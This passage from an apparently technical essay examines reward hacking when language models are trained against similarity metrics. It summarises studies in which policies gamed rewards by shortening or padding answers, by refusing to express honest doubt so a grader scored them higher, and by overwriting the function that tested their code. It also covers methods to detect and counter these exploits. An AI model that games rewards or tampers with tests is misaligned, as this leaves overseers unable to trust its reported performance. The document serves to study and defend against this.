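The first 100 steps probably helped, because 57% is almost three standard errors above 50%. After that, ROUGE-L keeps rising while the ratings stay flat. The third column suggests that ROUGE-L rises mostly because the answers get shorter. If every answer had the average length, the longest common subsequence at step 100 would be about 41 words. Cutting the answers to 115 words while keeping that subsequence the same length would raise ROUGE-L from 0.29 to 0.36. That is most of the later gain, so the policy has mainly learned how long the references are. People may be happy with shorter answers, but a team that wants them can ask for them directly.

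A modest decline could also look flat, because the difference between two of these percentages is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Raters may miss factual errors, or gains on some kinds of prompt may cancel losses on others. The team should have people compare step 400 directly with step 100, look at each type of prompt separately and run a fact check. If the team finds no benefit, it should keep the version from step 100.

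### Planted cases

A team can also test a score before any training by writing texts whose correct ranking is obvious.

| Planted text | Where it should rank | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| The critique, copied in place of a revision | Below any real revision | The score rewards parroting |
| The reference with a "not" added | Below a correct paraphrase | The score rewards wording over meaning |
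| A correct paraphrase with few shared words | Near the top | The score penalises good answers |
| The first half of the reference | Below the whole reference | The score overlooks omissions |
| A correct answer followed by unrelated text | Below the answer alone | The score rewards or ignores padding |

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics with artificial errors. BERTScore handled truncated summaries badly, and MAUVE, a metric built on GPT-2, was insensitive to errors at the beginning or middle of a text.

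A failed case shows that an exploit would raise the reward, but the policy may not have found it. The team should also search the policy's outputs for the same pattern and check whether it becomes more common during training.

### How learned metrics come to reward the wrong pattern

With planted cases, a team can find only the flaws that someone thinks of. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) show three ways in which a metric learned from human judgements can acquire unexpected flaws. They demonstrate each with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. They trained a classifier to recognise valid grids, then used its estimate of the probability that a grid is valid as the reward for a model that completes grids.

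| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05% of examples were invalid grids labelled valid, and only these ended in 7 | 99.3% | About 85% of outputs ended in 7, and under 15% were valid |
| Natural spurious correlation | Almost every invalid grid repeated a number in its last nine cells | 99.9% | 92.8% of outputs without such a repeat were still wrong, early in training |
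| Shift of distribution | Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% of outputs were valid |

In the first experiment, supervised training on the same noisy examples produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The mislabelled examples did little harm until reinforcement learning pushed the policy toward the pattern they shared. The classifier's high accuracy on existing examples did not reveal the problem, because the policy shifted to producing the few kinds of grid that the classifier got wrong.

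Pang and colleagues found similar failures in real text. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in a set of translations as free of errors, so a metric trained on those marks favoured ellipses. After a model was trained with that metric, more than three quarters of its translations contained an ellipsis. In a summarisation task, the shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven tokens, but over 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two.

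The BLEURT experiment is the closest to a similarity reward, since BLEURT compares a translation with a reference. Training on it raised the average score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long source texts became more repetitive as the score rose. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 repeated more than 40% of their three-token sequences. BLEURT gave outputs that repetitive an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for outputs with little repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't solve the problem. A team that looked only at the overall average would have missed the repetition, so teams should also check scores by length and topic.

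Fixed formulas such as ROUGE don't learn from ratings, so mislabelled ratings can't distort their scores, but wrong references can. The encoders behind cosine similarity and BERTScore learn from data and may handle unfamiliar text badly.

### Describing the exploit in words

Searching thousands of outputs for an unknown exploit is slow. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimize a model's written instructions instead of its parameters, so that people can read what raised the reward. A model answers a batch of tasks, then a stronger model reads the answers and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the average reward on the batch rises, the program keeps the new version as a candidate for further rewriting.

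In one of the three environments, a model links words through common phrases and then has to criticise its own solution. The grader reads this criticism, so honest doubts lower the reward. One optimised prompt contained instructions to call every link valid and never express doubt. That prompt earned a reward of 0.63 but scored only 0.24 on a measure that also required real self-criticism.

A monitoring model checked whether each prompt described an exploit. Depending on the environment, 78% to 87% of the prompts it flagged led to hacking in at least 40% of the cases where hacking was possible. Deleting the instructions that described exploits reduced hacking and raised the true reward. Reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many answers from the model as the search did.

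But in two environments, the search rarely found the exploit unless the researchers told the stronger model to look for one. In two environments, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so a trained policy could find exploits that the prompts miss.

Biddulph and Carroll didn't test a similarity reward, but the method should carry over easily. If the reward were cosine similarity to a critique, an optimised prompt that said "reuse the reviewer's phrases" would reveal an incentive to parrot. The search could still miss a habit the model already has, because the prompt wouldn't need to ask for it. It would also tend to miss side effects that don't raise the reward, such as the "Certainly!" that spread during training on BLEU.

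### Attacking the reward on purpose

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the known fix on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak attacking model rather than a sound reward.

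Some of these differences may be harmless. On inputs that the bug report described, the patches differed from the known fix in 8.2% and 21.8% of the tasks. The attacker also sometimes solved the problem by accident. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 the known fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix.

Rajan also checked data already used to train a coding agent. Tests had accepted all 873 solutions examined, but 19.4% gave a different result from the known fix on a case in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 wrong. Repairing the tests was also difficult, as 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote rejected the correct fix.

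These rewards came from running tests. To apply the audit to a similarity reward, a team would ask a model for wrong answers that score as high as possible on ROUGE-L or cosine similarity, then have people or a program confirm that they are wrong. Scoring the answers would be easy because computing similarity doesn't require running code, but confirming the errors would take more work. The team should also run any new planted cases on correct answers, since a repair to the reward can cause it to reject them.

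### Penalising or discarding

Once a team can detect an exploit, it can subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged outputs or discard those outputs from the training update. A 2025 experiment compared the two on programming problems that the small model Qwen3-4B could cheat on by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, penalties cut this to about zero and discarding cut it to 0.9%. With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented cheating more reliably than discarding did, but they also reduced the model's programming ability more.

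That experiment did not use a similarity reward, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a copied critique scores 1.0, an honest revision scores 0.4 and a detector catches half of the copies. With a penalty of 1.0 for each copy caught, copies still average 0.5, which is more than an honest revision scores. For copies to average less, the penalty must exceed 1.2, which is the 0.6 difference in scores divided by the share of copies caught. If the team discards flagged copies instead, training still favours the undetected ones because they score 1.0.

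The detector also must not flag revisions that use a critique's words for good reason, as the one about Mother's Day did. A team can avoid needing a detector by changing the reward, for example by giving a critic a bonus only for a correct verdict, or giving a repair model no reward for returning the original code.

### Does a reference protect against hacking?

Comparing each output with a good reference answer did not prevent reward hacking in *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a chatbot for emotional support. The reward model had learned from pairs of answers in which the better one was typically longer. When the researchers used its score directly, the policy began to hack it after about 3,000 samples, and its answers suddenly became much longer. When the researchers instead rewarded the probability that an answer was better than a fixed reference, hacking began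 after about 4,000 samples.

In this comparison, using a reference only delayed the problem, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes training more robust. The reward model could still score a long answer above the reference because of its length. A different reward model that also used references showed no such spike, so the choice of model probably mattered more than the reference.

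Their reference was an answer to beat, whereas a similarity reward favors answers that resemble the reference. This should discourage endlessly long answers, because ROUGE-L F1 eventually falls as an answer grows. Text on an unrelated subject would also score poorly, because it would share few words with the reference.

However, many wrong answers remain close to the reference. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a reward as a compression of many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. For example, replacing one word of a 20-word reference with another from a 10,000-word vocabulary can produce 199,980 different texts, all with a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.95. Some contain a harmless synonym, while others name the wrong drug or change "must" to "may", and the score does not favor the harmless ones.

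Adding references doesn't necessarily help. If the score uses the best match, each new reference lets more near-copies score well despite containing an error.
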